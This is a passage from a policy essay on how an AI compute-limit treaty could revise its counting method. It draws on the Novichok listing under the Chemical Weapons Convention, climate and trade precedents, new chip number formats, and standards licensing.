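Nobody completed this procedure for the chemical lists until after the Salisbury poisoning of March 2018. The lists did not include Novichok agents. According to *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020), Western governments knew of these agents by the 1990s but kept them out of the negotiations to protect intelligence sources and avoid publicising a new class of weapon. After the attack came two competing proposals, and the dates below come mainly from the OPCW decisions on them, *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) and *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019).

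| Date | Canada, the Netherlands and the United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October 2018 | Propose two families of Novichok agents | |
| 29 November 2018 | | Proposes five groups of chemicals |
| 14 January 2019 | Council recommends adoption | |
| 25 February 2019 | | Council does not recommend adoption |
| April 2019 | Russia objects, so the Conference must decide | |
| 24 September 2019 | | Drops the fifth group |
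| 27 November 2019 | Conference adopts the proposal | Conference adopts the revised proposal |
| 7 June 2020 | In force | In force |

The Moscow Times' *Chemical Weapons Agency Agrees to Ban Soviet-Era Nerve Agents* reported that Russia had dissociated itself from the Council's consensus in January without breaking it. Russia's later objection delayed the change but could not stop it. Russia then suggested merging the two proposals. The other sponsors refused, and Russia dropped its fifth group of chemicals after the OPCW's staff concluded that they did not meet the criteria for the list. The Conference adopted both proposals by consensus. Agreed technical criteria had let rivals settle this question while they still disagreed on others. At the same session, Russia and China voted against the OPCW's budget, which passed by 106 votes to 19, according to McLeish's *Chemical arms control and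 disarmament*.

The convention's general ban already covered Novichok agents, so the listing added only duties to declare the chemicals and admit inspectors. The general ban still mattered because one new entry covered a single compound, and Costanzi and Koblentz warned in April 2020 that its close relatives remained unlisted. That August, someone poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny with an unlisted type of Novichok agent, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. An AI agreement could likewise forbid parties to exceed the limit by exploiting a gap in the counting method. Such a clause would give inspectors no number to check, but it would prevent a party from claiming that the gap made its conduct legal.

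### Six hundred days in AI

The joint proposal entered into force exactly 600 days after it was submitted. Even without an objection, the procedure can take 360 days, including a 180-day waiting period that gives governments time to adapt their laws. National formalities may add further delay. The Government of Canada's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2021) gives February 2021 as the date the change took effect for Canada, eight months after the OPCW's date.

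Nvidia now aims to release a new generation of data-centre chips every year, so one or two could arrive in 600 days. Leading AI developers typically release several models in that time. At the rate of progress assumed earlier, better algorithms would cut the compute needed for a given ability to about a sixth over the same period.

The last of these changes concerns the limit, and a better counting method cannot address it. Governments would have to decide whether to lower the limit, which they may find harder than agreeing on a chip's speed. Revisions to the limit should therefore run separately from technical revisions, so that a dispute over the limit does not leave inspectors with outdated measurements.

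### When a new number format doubles the rate

Nvidia's Blackwell chips, announced in 2024, added a 4-bit format with twice the nominal rate of their 8-bit format. A new format like this could make an agreement's table of peak rates wrong as soon as chips that use it are released.

Suppose the developer in the earlier example installs 20,000 new chips. Each performs 10¹⁵ operations per second in the old format, the only rate in the table, and 2 × 10¹⁵ in a new one. Over 104 days at 40 per cent utilisation, inspectors would calculate 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations, but chips using only the new format would have performed 1.44 × 10²⁶. The developer could finish its declared run in 52 days and use the other 52 for a secret run of the same size. Power readings would not expose this if the figure for operations per joule was equally out of date.

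Simply doubling the rate in the table would create the opposite error. An honest developer that kept to the old format would appear to have performed 1.44 × 10²⁶ operations and exceeded a limit of 10²⁶. Developers also often keep sensitive parts of the calculation in a more precise format. If 70 per cent of operations used the new format and 30 per cent the old, at the same utilisation, the average peak rate would be:

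10¹⁵ ÷ (0.7 ÷ 2 + 0.3) ≈ 1.54 × 10¹⁵ operations per second

The total over 104 days would then be 1.11 × 10²⁶. Experts would have to measure which mixtures of formats developers use in practice, and the agreement would need a rule to apply during the months this takes.

### A revision cycle for the counting method

A fixed annual review would catch gradual changes, but some events should start a review at once:

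- a new chip or format changes a peak rate in the table by more than 10 per cent
- a joint measurement differs from a declared total by more than the agreed uncertainty
- experts from either side show how to lower the count without doing less computing
- ISO and IEC publish a new edition of the counting rules.

Provisional rules have precedents. The WTO's food agreement lets a member act on incomplete evidence if it seeks more evidence and reviews the measure within a reasonable time. The IMO invited governments to apply its new sulphur verification procedure before it entered into force, so that they would all check fuel the same way, according to IBIA's *Changes to sulphur verification procedures under MARPOL Annex VI*. An invitation might be too weak for an AI agreement, because a party that benefited from an outdated figure could decline it, so the provisional rule should start automatically.

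For the new chips, inspectors could calculate the total twice, once with each rate. They would accept the result if both totals were below the limit, and treat it as a possible violation if both were above. For the site in the example, the limit falls between the two totals, 7.2 × 10²⁵ and 1.44 × 10²⁶, so nobody could allege a violation from the higher one alone. The site's owner would have to keep detailed records and let inspectors repeat more samples of the work to establish which format the chips used.

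One workable timetable would be:

| Days after notice | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | A party or the joint technical group reports the change and supplies the manufacturer's figures |
| 14 | The provisional rule starts |
| 120 | The joint group reports measurements from research clusters in both countries |
| 150 | The commission approves the new figures, unless the United States or China objects |
| 150–330 | Developers report totals under both the old and the new method |
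| 330 | The new method replaces the old one and the provisional rule ends |

Running both methods for six months lets engineers find mistakes before a verdict depends on the new one, and lets governments see whether the revision has corrected a measurement or changed a definition. Updating a peak rate corrects a measurement, so the limit can stay the same. But if the parties decided to count each operation in the new format as half an operation, a run of 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations with the 70/30 mixture would be counted as 4.7 × 10²⁵, and developers could do about 1.5 times as much training under the same limit. That change should need the same approval as raising the limit.

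This cycle takes 11 months if nobody objects. If either power objects, the provisional rule should continue, because otherwise the party that preferred the old figure could restore it by refusing to agree. A government whose rival had more of the new chips might still be tempted to prolong the dispute to keep the rival under extra inspections. The agreement could reduce that temptation by requiring the same extra inspections at a fixed number of sites on each side and sending any dispute older than a year to ministers.

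### What happens to earlier declarations

A revised method could make an old declaration look false even though the developer had followed the rules of the time. Article 5 of the *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997) addresses this problem by applying revised methods for estimating emissions only to commitment periods that governments adopt after the revision. The same rule covers the factors that convert other gases into carbon dioxide equivalents. Climate scientists had raised the factor for methane from 21 to 25 by 2007, but countries used 21 throughout the first period, 2008 to 2012, and switched to 25 in the second.

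The chemical convention had no explicit rule for the transition, so the OPCW's staff had to work one out. According to the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020), states did not have to amend the forecasts they had filed for 2020, and their reports on that year's activities had to cover the new chemicals only from 7 June. Costanzi and Koblentz pointed out that states also did not have to declare facilities they had dismantled before that date. Russia had announced in April 2018 that it would demolish the centre where, according to former Soviet scientists, the Novichok programme began.

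An AI agreement could require each training run to be judged by the method in force when the run began. To stop developers from starting runs early and extending them indefinitely, the agreement could let the old method apply for at most six months after it is replaced. Any later training, including fine-tuning, would be measured by the new method and added to the earlier total.

Developers should keep the underlying records, including chip-hours, number formats and power readings, as well as the totals, even after they sell or dismantle a cluster. Inspectors could then recalculate old runs under a revised method to see how much computing had taken place, without treating a higher result as a violation. Falsifying records would still be a violation, because no change of method could excuse it.

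### Paywalls, patents and translation

ISO standards often cost more than 100 Swiss francs each. Governments could easily pay this, but it would discourage students, journalists and independent researchers who might find flaws in the method. Courts may also object to charging people to read their legal obligations. In 2024 the European Union's highest court ruled that the public had a right of free access to several toy safety standards because they formed part of EU law.

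The parties could pay ISO and IEC a single fee to make the counting method free. The two bodies' joint committee on information technology already offers some of its standards for free. Copying the method into an annex would also make it free, but the parties would first need the copyright holders' permission. This problem does not arise with the Radio Regulations because the ITU owns the recommendations they cite and publishes them in a volume of the Regulations.

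Patents can restrict who may use a published standard. ISO, IEC and the ITU share a policy under which patent holders declare whether they will license a required technique free of charge, on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, or not at all. If a holder refuses, the committee must leave the technique out. The policy does not bind companies that take no part in the committee, and courts in China, Europe and the United States have disagreed about what royalty is reasonable. The commission should therefore approve an edition only after a patent search and written promises of free licences for verification. It should also name an alternative technique where one exists, in case an unknown patent holder appears later.

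An agreement between China and the United States would probably have equally authentic Chinese and English texts, but ISO's official languages are English, French and Russian. A Chinese translation of a standard might turn a requirement into a recommendation by mistake. The parties could approve a Chinese text along with each edition and attach worked examples that describe imaginary training runs and give the exact totals a correct reading produces. If engineers using the two texts got different totals, they would know that one text was wrong before an inspection depended on it.

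### Disputes, and a party that leaves the standards body

The wording that ties an agreement to a standard can be disputed even when it is translated accurately. In a case about the European ban on beef from hormone-treated cattle, a WTO panel read the duty to base measures on international standards as a duty to conform to them. The WTO's Appellate Body disagreed in 1998, ruling that a measure can be based on a standard without matching it, though the ban still failed on other grounds. An AI agreement should therefore require developers to calculate the total "in accordance with" a named edition of the standard, not merely "based on" it.

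Some disputes will be about engineering, such as whether a new type of chip instruction counts as one operation or two. The ISO and IEC committee that wrote the rules would be an awkward judge, since most of its members would come from countries outside the dispute and it meets only occasionally. The joint technical group could answer such questions within a fixed period and publish the answers for later cases. If the group is divided, a possible fallback is the approach in the WTO's food agreement, under which panels should seek advice from experts they choose in consultation with both sides.

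A party might also leave the standards body while remaining in the agreement, perhaps after a quarrel over sanctions or a lost vote. With an undated reference, it would have to follow rules written without its engineers. A dated reference avoids this, because the party keeps the edition it accepted and can veto the next one in the commission. But repeated vetoes would leave the method out of date, and ISO and IEC might not want to maintain a text that one of its main users no longer helped write.

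Before they sign, the parties should obtain a permanent licence to copy, translate and modify the counting method. The licence would let the joint technical group continue from the last accepted edition, or take it to another body, if one of the parties left ISO or IEC. Without it, ISO and IEC could use their copyright to stop the group from publishing a corrected version, even if both governments had approved the correction.
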